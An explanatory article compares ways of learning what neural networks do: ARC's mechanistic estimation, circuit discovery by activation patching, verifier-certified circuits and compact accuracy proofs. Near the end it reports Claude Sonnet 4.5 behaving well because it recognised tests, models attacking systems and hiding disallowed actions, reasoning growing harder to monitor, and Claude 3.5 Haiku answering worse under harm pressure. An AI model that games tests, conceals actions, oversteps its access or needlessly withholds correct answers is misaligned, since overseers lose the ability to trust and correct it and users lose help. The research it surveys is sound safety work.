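# Estimating neural network behaviour by formal reasoning instead of sampling or circuit discovery

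## Three ways to learn what a network does: sampling, intervention and deduction

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of constants, which training sets automatically. Nobody specifies in advance what the trained function will do, so people have to find out afterwards, nearly always by experiment. They run the network on test inputs, or they change its internals and observe the effect. A few researchers are trying a third approach, which is to work out the behaviour from the constants themselves and arrive at either a proven bound or a reasoned numerical estimate.

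The main groups working on deduction are the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and Jason Gross with his collaborators. ARC, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Paul Christiano founded and now runs, seeks formal explanations of network behaviour to further its stated mission of aligning future machine learning systems with human interests. Gross and his collaborators write proofs about how well small networks perform.

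### What a network computes

The simplest kind of network is the multilayer perceptron, or MLP. It takes a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer first multiplies the incoming list by a grid of constants, the *weights*, so that every new number is a weighted sum of all the old ones. It then applies a simple fixed function to each result. The usual choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. The numbers that come out are the layer's *activations*, and each place in the list is a *neuron*. With two hidden layers (the layers between input and output) the whole function is

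M(x) = W₃ ReLU(W₂ ReLU(W₁ x)),

where W₁, W₂ and W₃ are the grids of weights. Without the ReLU steps the three multiplications would collapse into one, and predicting the average output would be trivial. The ReLUs make the problem hard.

A network with one input x and two hidden neurons is small enough to follow by hand. The first neuron computes ReLU(x), the second computes ReLU(−x), and the output is their sum, which equals the absolute value of x. For x = 3 the neurons hold 3 and 0, and for x = −3 they hold 0 and 3, so the output is 3 both times. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies larger networks, including one with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each. That network has 327,680 weights, still far fewer than a commercial language model.

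Describing how a network behaves in general requires an *input distribution*, D, which specifies the possible inputs and how often each occurs. In some of the work, each input number follows a bell curve (a Gaussian). In other work, the input is a string of n bits, with every string equally likely. The *expected output*, written E[M(x)] with x drawn from D, is the average of M(x) over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. People who train networks care more about the *loss*, a score for how bad an output is. The expected loss is the same kind of average, with one more function applied to each output before averaging.

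A failure rate is also an average. Let C be a checker that returns 1 when an output is a failure and 0 otherwise. The average of C(M(x)) over D is the fraction of inputs on which the network fails, so the failure rate has no definite value until someone specifies D.

### Three sources of evidence

**Sampling**, also called Monte Carlo, is the standard way to estimate such an average. One draws inputs at random from D, runs the network on each, and averages the outputs. For the absolute-value network with a standard Gaussian input, 100 runs typically give an estimate within about 0.06 of the true average, and 10,000 runs within about 0.006. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so each further decimal digit takes a hundred times as many. Sampling works well without any knowledge of how the network works, and it is no less accurate for a more complicated network so long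 as the outputs are no more spread out. It does badly on rare events. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025), ARC's vice president of research, considers the case of a billion runs. These may well include no example of a failure rarer than one in a billion, and a change in the inputs can make such a failure much more common. Sampling also doesn't explain why the average is what it is. Christiano, in *returning to arc* (2026), observes that anyone can measure how often OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems, but nobody can predict the rate by analysing how the model works.

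In an **intervention**, the experimenter runs the network, overwrites part of its internal activity (with zeros, say, or with activations recorded on a different input) and observes how the output changes. Holding the second neuron of the absolute-value network at zero leaves the output correct for positive inputs but makes it zero for negative ones, which is good evidence that the second neuron handles negative inputs. Researchers use these experiments to identify *circuits*, subsets of a network's components that they claim produce a particular behaviour. Unlike plain sampling, intervention provides causal information about which components matter and something about what they do. But each experiment uses particular inputs, so anyone who concludes that a component does the same job on all other inputs assumes that the tested ones are typical, as one does when estimating an average from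 a sample.

**Deduction** calculates a network's behaviour from its weights and the input distribution, without running the network on any inputs. In the small network, ReLU sets the negative half of the bell curve to zero, and a short integral gives the first neuron's average as 1/√(2π), about 0.399. By symmetry the second neuron has the same average, and averages add, so the expected output is about 0.798. Wu and colleagues compare this to a definite integral, which one can approximate by evaluating the function at random points but can compute with far less work from a closed formula where one exists. An exact calculation is usually out of reach for a real network, so they hope instead for the equivalent of a series that converges quickly to the integral. They have found one for wide networks with random, untrained weights. Their method passes an approximate description of the activations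 from layer to layer, and it is more accurate than sampling for the same amount of compute. However, it depends on the weights being random, and Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) describes extending it to trained networks as essential and much harder.

### What structure buys, and what it risks

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a deliberately simple example of why deduction could do better than sampling on networks that matter. Suppose someone studies a checker C and finds that it reports a catastrophe only when three conditions all hold. If the structure of the network and of the input distribution shows that the conditions are independent, and if each holds on one input in a million, then the probability of catastrophe is the product of their probabilities, 10⁻¹⁸.

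Estimating the probability of a catastrophe by running the whole system until one occurs would take roughly 10¹⁸ samples, or more than thirty years at a billion runs a second. Estimating the three conditions separately takes about a million samples each, three million in all. These counts are rough, since a one-in-a-million event will occur only about once in a million samples. Estimating each probability to within ten per cent would take more like a hundred million samples per condition, which is still far fewer than 10¹⁸. The example combines sampling, which gives the three probabilities, with deduction, which justifies multiplying them. Someone who also understood the structure of each condition might need even fewer samples.

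The estimate depends on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

The same numbers illustrate the difference between a *proven bound* and a *reasoned estimate*. Someone who knows only that each condition has probability 10⁻⁶ can prove that all three hold together with probability at most 10⁻⁶, however the conditions are related. That bound is very weak if the true probability is 10⁻¹⁸. The figure 10⁻¹⁸ is a best guess given what one knows. It is much more informative than the bound if the reasoning is sound, but badly wrong if the reasoning missed some connection between the conditions. Gross and his collaborators accept the drawbacks of proof and aim for bounds, while ARC mostly aims for estimates.

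Wu and colleagues prove that their estimator has a small squared error on average over random draws of the weights. The algorithm takes a particular network's weights as input and produces an estimate for that network, but the guarantee covers only the average, so the error can still be large for some networks.

### What "mechanistic" means

ARC calls the estimates it wants *mechanistic*, a label that depends on the kind of inference used. The word is used more loosely in "mechanistic interpretability", the wider field that tries to explain networks through their internal parts. A listener asked Hilton how ARC's meaning differed from the usual one, which they both took to involve tracing a path through a graph of components. Hilton replied that some of ARC's algorithms have no obvious graph.

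*Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with a network that takes n bits as input, so there are 2ⁿ possible inputs. Based on the only available argument about the network, its average output should be 0. If we then run it on 100 inputs and get 1 every time, a sampling estimator returns 1. A mechanistic estimator counts those 100 outputs as 1 and keeps the predicted average of 0 for all the other inputs, so it returns 100/2ⁿ, which is about 0.0001 when n = 20.

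This is a bad bet on that network. If the hundred inputs were drawn at random, we can be 95 per cent confident that at least 97 per cent of all inputs produce a 1, whatever the network looks like inside. ARC accepts that random samples are usually representative, but objects that the sampler has inferred that *some* reason exists for the run of 1s without finding out what it is. A mechanistic estimator may extend the pattern to unchecked inputs, and so return 1, only when someone supplies the reason for the pattern. ARC believes that if the network always outputs 1, a short explanation exists. The approach depends on this belief, because without the explanation the mechanistic answer in this example is wrong. ARC's formal conjecture that mechanistic estimates can match sampling is also based on this belief.

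No formal definition of "mechanistic" exists. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, still described the definition as informal in December 2026. The nearest thing to one is a set of working rules that Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, gave in June 2026 in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*. The general rule is never to assume, for any object at all, that behaviour one has not seen resembles behaviour one has. Winer spells out four cases:

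- If a model's loss is low on 100 random inputs, do not assume that its average loss is low.
- If a neuron in layer 6 and a neuron in layer 8 are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, do not assume that they are correlated in general.
- Do not assume it either if the 100 samples come from a description of layer 4's activations that was itself a product of deduction.
- If you derive some very complicated object from the model by mechanistic means and try it on 100 samples, do not take the sample average for the object's true average.

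The second rule applies to much of the evidence that people gather from inside networks, including intervention results when people generalise from the inputs tested. The last two rules prevent someone from doing a little deduction, sampling the result and calling the whole method mechanistic.

Winer is this strict because training has pushed the model's weights hard towards behaviour that looks good to people, and quite possibly towards fooling them, so good behaviour on the cases someone checked is weaker evidence than it seems. Nothing has optimised the outside world in that way, so he doesn't object to using samples to learn how often users ask for homework help or relationship advice, which no one could deduce anyway.

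*Competing with sampling* offers the rough rule of thumb that mechanistic estimation uses no random sampling, but warns that this is not quite right. A mechanistic estimator may choose what to examine at random. Winer, for example, considers how often whole numbers below 2³⁰ have an even number of prime factors, scoring each number +1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd, and estimating the average score. A sampler scores m random numbers and divides the total by m. Winer's mechanistic estimator may score the same m numbers, but it divides the total by 2³⁰, on the assumption that the remaining scores average zero and that no score tells you about any other. The rule also fails for quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which replace random test points with carefully spaced ones and often beat ordinary sampling. Hilton and colleagues do not count these methods as mechanistic, presumably because the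 chosen points still stand in for all the others.

Winer acknowledges that his prime-factor estimator could perform terribly. It rests on two assumptions, and when he wrote, mathematicians had proved only one of them, that the scores average out to zero. He calls such assumptions *heuristic*, meaning quantitative approximations that may lack a rigorous justification. A typical mechanistic estimate chains many of them together. ARC replies that where an assumption fails, some better argument will explain the failure, and the estimator can take that argument into account.

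"Mechanistic" still lacks a definition. Hilton says that few borderline cases remain within ARC, but he grants that outsiders can't yet use the concept to check ARC's verdicts. For now, a claim that an algorithm is mechanistic depends partly on the judgement of the people who built it, though anyone can measure the algorithm's accuracy and how much compute it uses.

### Explanations for algorithms to read

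Other interpretability teams have scaled back their aim of explaining networks completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but that over the past year it has moved substantially towards work that could affect safety sooner. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, report that Google DeepMind's team has also moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

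ARC still aims to explain networks in full, but the explanation is meant for an algorithm, whereas most interpretability research aims to give people a partial understanding. *Competing with sampling* argues that the structures inside networks will generally be too complex for a person to understand fully. The explanation ARC has in mind is written in a formal language, and may be as long as the network's list of weights and just as incomprehensible. An algorithm takes it as input and returns an estimate.

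In *returning to arc*, Christiano splits the programme into two bets. The first is that every regularity in what a computation does has a good explanation. He thinks this is very likely, and close to what most working mathematicians and physicists already assume. The second, which he gives less than even odds, is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity. If that is right, then whenever gradient descent (the usual training procedure) can produce a behaviour, a similar search could produce its explanation.

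Hilton uses "explanation" to mean only a string of symbols that allows an algorithm to make deductive estimates, and he judges the string by how good those estimates are. He concedes that the word may be a poor one, and it is fair to question whether it suits a string that no person can follow.

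## Finding circuits by intervention and checking them

Most of what people know about how language models work internally comes from intervention. Deduction has to compete with this method, which already works on commercial models but has well-documented weaknesses.

### Patching a circuit in GPT-2

In the standard example, from 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, continues sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI).

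GPT-2 is a *transformer*. It splits text into *tokens* (words or pieces of words) and computes a list of activations at each token's position. Every layer has an MLP, which works on one position at a time, and several *attention heads*, which bring in information from earlier positions. The model then computes a score, called a *logit*, for each possible next token. The logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John" measures how well the model does the task.

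**Activation patching** finds the heads on which this difference depends:

1. Run the model on the sentence about John and Mary, the *clean* prompt, and record the logit difference.
2. Run it on a *corrupted* prompt with the same structure but three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", and store the output of every head.
3. Run the clean prompt again, but replace one head's output with its stored output from the corrupted prompt, and let the later layers carry on from there.
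4. Record how far the logit difference falls, then do the same for every other head.

If the difference drops sharply, the head carried information about the names. A head that encodes only the grammar has much the same output on both prompts, so the swap changes little.

Replacing a head's output changes what every later component receives (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*). To find which heads pass information to which, an experimenter can patch a single connection, or *edge*, so that only one later component receives the stored value. Wang and colleagues used such experiments to find a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads. Roughly, some heads detect the name that occurs twice, others steer attention away from it, and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

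### Automating the search

Finding the IOI circuit took a lot of manual work. In 2023 Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated part of this work with the ACDC algorithm. ACDC starts with the whole network, works backwards from the output, and ablates each edge in turn. If the model's predictions change by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge permanently, so the threshold determines the size of the circuit. Two rival methods avoid testing edges one by one. Subnetwork Probing uses gradient descent to learn which components it can switch off together, and Head Importance Scoring estimates the effect of each ablation from gradients.

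These algorithms are no longer used, at least for the largest models. In March 2025 Anthropic published *attribution graphs* of its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Neurons in such models can be hard to interpret, so the team first trained a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of *features* that each tend to be active for one recognisable thing. For each prompt, they fixed the attention patterns at the values the original model had. This made the influence of one feature on another linear, so they could calculate the strength of each edge instead of measuring it by ablation. They kept the strongest edges and checked the resulting graph by intervening on the original model. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". When the team swapped in features for California, the model output "Sacramento".

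This method is partly deductive, because the edge strengths follow from the weights. But each graph covers only one prompt, and it describes the substitute, which only approximates the original. Nanda and colleagues cite this approximation error as one reason Google DeepMind lost faith in complete reverse-engineering, and they see no sign that the error is going away.

### Testing a circuit

Finding components that matter does not show that they are enough. The usual test of *faithfulness* keeps the proposed circuit, ablates everything else, and measures how much of the behaviour survives. For IOI the score is

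100 × (logit difference with everything outside the circuit ablated) ÷ (logit difference of the full model).

A score of 100 per cent means that the circuit favours "Mary" as strongly as the whole model does. A negative score means that the circuit favours "John", and a score above 100 per cent means that it favours "Mary" more strongly than the model does. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87 per cent.

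The tester must choose what replaces the ablated activations. Zeros are the simplest choice, but they are arbitrary and can push the network into a state it never reaches in normal use. Wang and colleagues used the average activation over a set of corrupted prompts (*mean ablation*). Others take the activation from a single corrupted prompt (*resample ablation*). Both methods remove the information that varies between prompts and keep what is constant, such as the fact that a name should come next.

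**Causal scrubbing**, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the nonprofit Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests a hypothesis about what components do, whereas faithfulness tests only a list of components. If a head conveys only which name occurs twice, for example, then replacing its output with its output on any other sentence with the same repeated name should preserve performance. The tester makes all the replacements that the hypothesis permits, at random and throughout the network, and measures how much performance remains. A large drop means that the hypothesis is wrong or incomplete. The full version makes separate replacements for every path from input to output. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller and colleagues consider the method often intractable in practice.

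### Scores that depend on the ablation

Miller and colleagues compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. They then varied the test while keeping the IOI circuit unchanged.

- Wang and colleagues specify their circuit by its edges but had tested it by ablating whole heads. Ablating edges instead gave substantially higher scores. With edges at the specified token positions, the version closest to the original hypothesis, the median was well over 100 per cent.
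- Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation. So did ablating at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit's specification.
- The score rose with the number of corrupted prompts used to compute the mean, and it was higher when the repeated name came first, as in the sentence about John and Mary, than when it came second. 
- Even the order of the arithmetic mattered. Computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores than averaging the logit differences first.

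The same circuit scored anywhere from below zero to above 100 per cent, depending on these choices. Even under a single procedure, scores varied widely between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent, presumably because the full model barely preferred either name on those prompts and the formula divided by a number close to zero. A circuit can therefore match the model on average but differ from it on many individual prompts.

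Miller and colleagues studied why the choice of ablation matters using tiny transformers that a tool named Tracr compiles from short programs, so the true algorithm is known in advance. One program reports, at each position, what fraction of the characters so far are the letter x. In the compiled network, one edge carries only the position of each token. This edge belongs in the circuit under zero ablation, which destroys the position information, but not under resample ablation, which leaves it intact because positions are the same for every input. Conmy and colleagues had searched with resample ablation but treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, and all three search algorithms described above seemed to fall short. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the search and the correct answer, all three algorithms recovered the circuit perfectly.

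A faithfulness score is useful for answering a narrow question, provided the tester states which ablation defines the task. It is poor evidence for the broader claim people usually want to make, that the model uses the circuit to perform the task.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Several explanations of the same network behaviour can all score perfectly. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for circuits that reproduce a network's behaviour with zero error. They found more than one, and a single circuit had several valid interpretations. They also started from candidate algorithms and checked whether swapping values inside the network always had the effect that the algorithm predicts. Several algorithms passed perfectly, and a single algorithm could fit several parts of the network equally well.

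Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe two teams that analysed the same algorithmic task and published apparently valid explanations of the same model, with mechanisms that contradict each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi see promise in compact proofs, which turn an interpretation into a bound on accuracy, so that rival interpretations can be compared by their bounds.

Some of this multiplicity may be harmless, since a network with redundant parts can contain two circuits that each suffice to produce the behaviour. Multiplicity matters more when a circuit is used for prediction, because circuits that agree on every tested input may disagree on untested ones.

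Requiring the *smallest* adequate circuit would leave fewer candidates, but a network with 72 components has about 5 × 10²¹ subsets to search. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham proved in 2025 that many versions of the search are computationally intractable even for MLPs. Practical algorithms therefore don't guarantee the smallest circuit. They usually remove one component at a time, which can leave unnecessary components in place. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) gives a simple example, a network with three hidden units, v₁ = ReLU(x), v₂ = ReLU(x) and v₃ = x, whose output is v₁ − v₂ + v₃, which equals x. Removing any one unit changes the output for positive x, so a one-at-a-time search keeps all three. But v₁ and v₂ cancel, so v₃ alone would give the same output.

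### Certifying a circuit over a region of inputs

Another weakness of the usual tests is that they check only a finite list of inputs. Hadad and colleagues address this with *neural network verifiers*, programs that prove statements about every input in a continuous region.

The absolute-value network, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), shows how checking a whole region can find an error that testing one input misses. Suppose someone proposes the first neuron alone as the circuit and holds the second at zero. At x = 0.1, the circuit and the network both output 0.1, so a test there finds no error. For every input within 0.2 of that point, from −0.1 to 0.3, the circuit's error is ReLU(−x), which is largest at x = −0.1, where it equals 0.1. The circuit therefore passes for the whole region with a tolerance of 0.15, but fails with a tolerance of 0.05, with x = −0.1 as a counterexample.

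Carrying a lowest and highest value through each layer in this way is cheap, but the bounds soon become loose. For the full network it gives ReLU(x) ≤ 0.3 and ReLU(−x) ≤ 0.1, hence an output of at most 0.4. The true maximum is 0.3, because the two neurons cannot both be at their highest for the same x. Better verifiers keep track of the dependence on x by bounding each ReLU with straight lines. If a neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, then

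ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here the upper lines are 0.75x + 0.075 and 0.075 − 0.25x. Their sum, 0.5x + 0.15, is at most 0.3 over the region, which is the true maximum. When the lines are too loose, the verifier splits the problem into one case where z is positive and one where it is negative. The ReLU is linear in each case, but every split can double the number of cases, and exact verification is NP-hard.

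To compare a circuit with its network, Hadad and colleagues join the two into one larger network and have a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, bound the difference between their outputs. They certify two properties:

- **Input robustness.** For every input in a small region around the given examples, the circuit's output stays within a set tolerance of the network's, with the other components held at fixed values.
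- **Patching robustness.** On the given examples, the circuit stays within the tolerance whatever values the other components take, so long as some input in the region produces those values.

They also prove what kind of *minimality* a search can guarantee. If repeated passes find no single component to remove, the circuit is locally minimal, and the three-unit example is minimal only in this sense. If enlarging a valid circuit never makes it invalid, there is a stronger guarantee that no group of components can be removed either. Certifying both kinds of robustness together ensures this property, provided that the patching region contains the input region and that any combination of individually reachable activations is also jointly reachable. The last requirement is demanding, since even two neurons that always hold equal values violate it.

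To find the smallest possible circuit, Hadad and colleagues look for groups of components that break the network when removed together. Under the same condition, every valid circuit must include at least one member of each group, which gives a lower limit on circuit size. In some runs on handwritten digits, the one-at-a-time search found a circuit of that size, so the circuit was provably as small as possible.

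The main experiment on input robustness used four small image networks. The components were neurons for digit images and *filters* (pattern detectors that slide across the image) for the other images. Each search used three images, and the conventional version checked the circuit only on those three.

| Network's task | Components | Circuit size, sampled / certified | Sampled circuits that hold over the region | Search time, sampled / certified |
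|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.3 s / 612 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.1 s / 991 s |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 72 | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.2 s / 2,971 s |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s / 180 s |

All the certified circuits hold over the region by construction. They are only slightly larger than the others, so most conventional circuits failed because they lacked a few components. Results for patching were similar, with between 33 and 63 per cent of the circuits found with zero or mean ablation still holding over the wider range of replacement values. The comparison somewhat favours certification, since a conventional search that also tried perturbed copies of the three images would probably have done better.

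The guarantee is also narrow. For the digits, each pixel value could move by only 0.01. When Hadad and colleagues raised this to 0.05, the certified circuit grew to 28.75 of the 31 neurons on average, which explains very little. In the classification tasks they compared only the logit of the correct class, so a certified circuit could still predict a different class than the network does. The certificate also covers the worst case near three images, not the average over an input distribution that a mechanistic estimate is meant to give.

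Computation time is the other obstacle. Each circuit took ten minutes in the digit network, which has 10,479 parameters. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models, and they are counting on verification to keep improving.

### What the large laboratories want from intervention

Google DeepMind's team announced in December 2025 that it was turning to "pragmatic" interpretability. Nanda and colleagues write that ambitious reverse-engineering, including their own, had disappointed them, and that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that now matter, which involve large models, long chains of reasoning and tool use. They also mention *self-repair*, in which other parts of a network can compensate for an ablated part, so the ablation does not cleanly reveal what that part was doing. The team now picks a concrete task that stands in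 for a safety goal, tries the simplest method first, and judges the work by results on that task.

In their leading example, Anthropic found before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had dropped to 0 per cent. But the model had also become much better at recognising tests. To suppress this awareness, researchers derived a direction in the model's activations from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. They did this without a circuit and with only a very partial understanding of the model. Nanda and colleagues warn that in such work it is hard to tell whether a change comes from suppressed test awareness or from a side effect of the intervention.

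Anthropic had similar reasons for the change of priorities that Lindsey set out on 3 December 2026. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know why. A model's written reasoning may also become less informative. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Both developments make inspecting activations directly more urgent.

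Some people object to the retreat from full understanding. One commenter on the DeepMind post argued that demanding a visible payoff within ten years steers people away from important science, since neither Newton nor Darwin could have met that deadline. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues on technical grounds in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field gave up too early. Cammarata attributes the apparent tangle in an early image model to its architecture and to weak tools. Cammarata's working hypothesis is that ordinary architectural improvements make 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret, and that most neurons in models with trillions of parameters are too. If this is right, researchers could look for circuits among a model's own neurons instead of in an approximate substitute.

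Intervention gives usable answers about models that deduction cannot analyse. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) includes a preliminary experiment on 129 multiple-choice questions that Claude 3.5 Haiku normally answers correctly. Under "harm pressure", when a correct answer would seem to assist something harmful, accuracy fell to 48.1 per cent. Steering a single feature brought it back to 93 per cent. No one can derive these accuracies from the model's weights, but the researchers could measure them by running the model.

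## Proving a lower bound on accuracy from an interpretation

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) derives lower bounds on accuracy from the weights of some very small networks. It turns an interpretation, an account of what each part of a network does, into a proof that the network answers correctly on at least a certain fraction of all inputs. With a good interpretation, the proof can be far shorter than a check of every input and still give a bound close to the true accuracy. The proof's length and the closeness of its bound therefore also measure the quality of the interpretation, without the arbitrary choice of ablation that makes faithfulness scores hard to compare.

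### A computation and an argument

A *compact proof* has two parts. The first is a computation, C, which takes a network's weights and returns a number. The second is an ordinary mathematical argument, Q, that this number never exceeds the true accuracy. The argument has to cover every network M of the given architecture, whatever its weights:

C(M) ≤ E[f(M(x))], with x drawn from D,

where f is 1 for a correct output and 0 for a wrong one. Running C on a particular network then gives a lower bound, b, on that network's accuracy. The interpretation guides the choice of C, but Q does not assume that the interpretation is true. If it is false, the bound still holds but will probably be low.

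Gross and colleagues measure the *length* of a proof by the number of FLOPs (arithmetic operations on floating-point numbers) needed to run C. They ignore the length of Q, which is short even compared with a list of the weights. The *tightness* of a proof is b divided by the true accuracy. At one extreme, C returns 0 for every network, which takes no computation but gives a *vacuous* bound, one that provides no information about the network's accuracy. At the other extreme, C runs the network on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most computation. An interpretation is useful to the extent that it allows a better combination of length and tightness than a mere compromise between these extremes.

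Any interpretation leaves parts of the network unexplained. Mean ablation and resample ablation replace the unexplained activations with typical values, but a proof must use **pessimal ablation**, which replaces them with the values that would hurt performance most. Suppose the explained part of a network scores the right answer 5 points above the next-best answer. If the unexplained part can change that gap by at most 3, the network is certainly right. If we can only prove that the change is at most 6, we have to count the input as a failure, even if the real change is 0.1.

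The published proofs have a gap because Q concerns exact real numbers, while computers round them. Gross and colleagues left the rounding errors to future work.

### A transformer that finds the largest of four numbers

The main test case is a task called Max-of-4. The network reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63, each a single token, and should output the largest. All 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, are equally likely. Gross and colleagues chose four numbers because that was the longest input for which they could feasibly check every case.

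The network is a transformer with one layer, one attention head and no MLP. It represents each position with 32 numbers and has 8,320 weights. Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random seeds, each on less than 2.5 per cent of the possible inputs. The copies' average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

The model gives its answer at the last position, and the weights affect that answer along three paths. The first sets how much attention the last position pays to each token. The second determines what the head adds to the output scores when it attends to a given token. The third, the *direct path*, bypasses the head and carries the effect of the last token. Because the model has only one layer, multiplying its weight matrices together reduces each path to a few tables of numbers, such as a 64 × 64 table with an attention score for each pair of last token and attended token.

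In this interpretation, the head attends more to larger tokens and copies what it attends to. The attention score rises by about 1.24 for each step up in token value, almost regardless of the last token. The model exponentiates these scores, so a token gets about 3.4 times as much attention as a token whose value is one lower. On the input 12, 40, 37, 25, the token 40 gets about 98 per cent of the attention. In the copying table, the largest entry in each row is the one for that row's own token, except for tokens up to about 6. Those exceptions matter only when all four tokens are that small, which happens on about one input in 7,000. The direct path and the order of the tokens contribute little. Setting the order's contribution to the attention scores to zero left the average accuracy essentially unchanged.

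### Shorter proofs, weaker bounds

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies for this network and ran them on all 151 copies. The longest strategy, brute force, uses none of the interpretation.

The cubic proof reduces the number of inputs to check. Leaving aside the small effects of order, a wrong answer scores higher than the right one only if a certain sum, with one term for each position, is positive. For the input 50, 7, 31, 20, the terms for 7 and 31 can't add up to more than twice the larger term. So if the model is right on 50, 7, 7, 20 and on 50, 31, 31, 20, it is also right on the original input. It is therefore enough to check combinations of a largest token, a last token and one other token. There are on the order of 64³, or 262,144, of these. For each choice of largest and last token, C finds which other tokens pass, assuming the worst order, and counts an input as correct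 only if all its other tokens pass.

The sub-cubic proofs can check only about 64² cases, so they can't examine the third token individually. The interpretation helps because a token three below the largest gets about a fortieth as much attention, so it hardly matters what the head copies from it. The proof therefore requires a minimum gap, usually between 1 and 5, between the largest token and the others. It assumes the worst case for tokens below the gap and counts inputs with a token inside the gap as failures. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, this rule counts about 6.9 per cent of inputs as failures.

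The proof needs a table of suitable gaps. The simplest way to find them takes longer than brute force, although Gross and colleagues expect it would be easy to speed up. Checking the gaps takes little computation, and only the checking counts towards the proof's length. The length therefore excludes the work of finding the proof and the human work of interpreting the network.

A sub-cubic proof also has to bound sums without trying every combination of their variables. Minimising each term separately does this, but can give a bound that is far too low. For example, let f = −y and g = y + z, where y is 0 or 10 and z is 0 or 1. The sum f + g equals z, so its minimum is 0. The separate minimums are −10 for f and 0 for g, which add up to −10, but the first requires y = 10 and the second requires y = 0.

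Gross and colleagues avoid most of this loss with what they call the **mean+diff trick**:

1. Average g over z, which gives y + 0.5.
2. Add this average to f. The result is −y + y + 0.5, which is 0.5 for either value of y.
3. Subtract the same average from g. This leaves z − 0.5, whose minimum is −0.5.
4. Add the two minima, which gives 0, the true answer.

The result is a valid lower bound for any f and g, and it is a good one when g varies much less with z than with y. The interpretation shows which parts of the network roughly meet this condition. In the sub-cubic proof, the trick raised the average certified accuracy from 0.349 to 0.702 with about the same amount of computation.

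The remaining strategies save work by approximating tables. A *singular value decomposition* (SVD) splits a table into a sum of patterns, each a single column multiplied by a single row, in decreasing order of size. In the table of attention scores, the first pattern has a size of about 7,800 and the second about 13. A proof can compute the first pattern exactly and bound the rest.

The table below gives averages over the 151 networks. Its last column shows the **unexplained dimensionality**, the number of free parameters it would still take to describe the network's behaviour completely if the structure assumed in the proof were right. Brute force assumes no structure, so it needs 64 output scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 2³⁰ numbers. The cubic proof needs only the tables for the three paths, about 12,800 numbers.

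| Proof | Certified accuracy | FLOPs | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Sub-cubic without mean+diff | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Approximate attention scores | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| The same, with errors bounded by SVD alone | 0.284 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Approximate direct path | 0.633 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
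| The same, with errors bounded by SVD alone | 0.0000034 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Attention scores bounded without multiplying out the leftover matrices | 0.316 | 2²¹ | 2¹² |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less compute than brute force, and its accuracy bound is less than five percentage points lower. The next reduction in compute is only sixteenfold and lowers the bound by another 25 points. The approximations save no more compute at this size, although the compute they need would grow more slowly for larger networks. The worst strategy certifies about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs, although it concerns the direct path, which hardly affects the output. The version that certifies 63 per cent has no better an interpretation, but it uses a better method of bounding the leftover errors.

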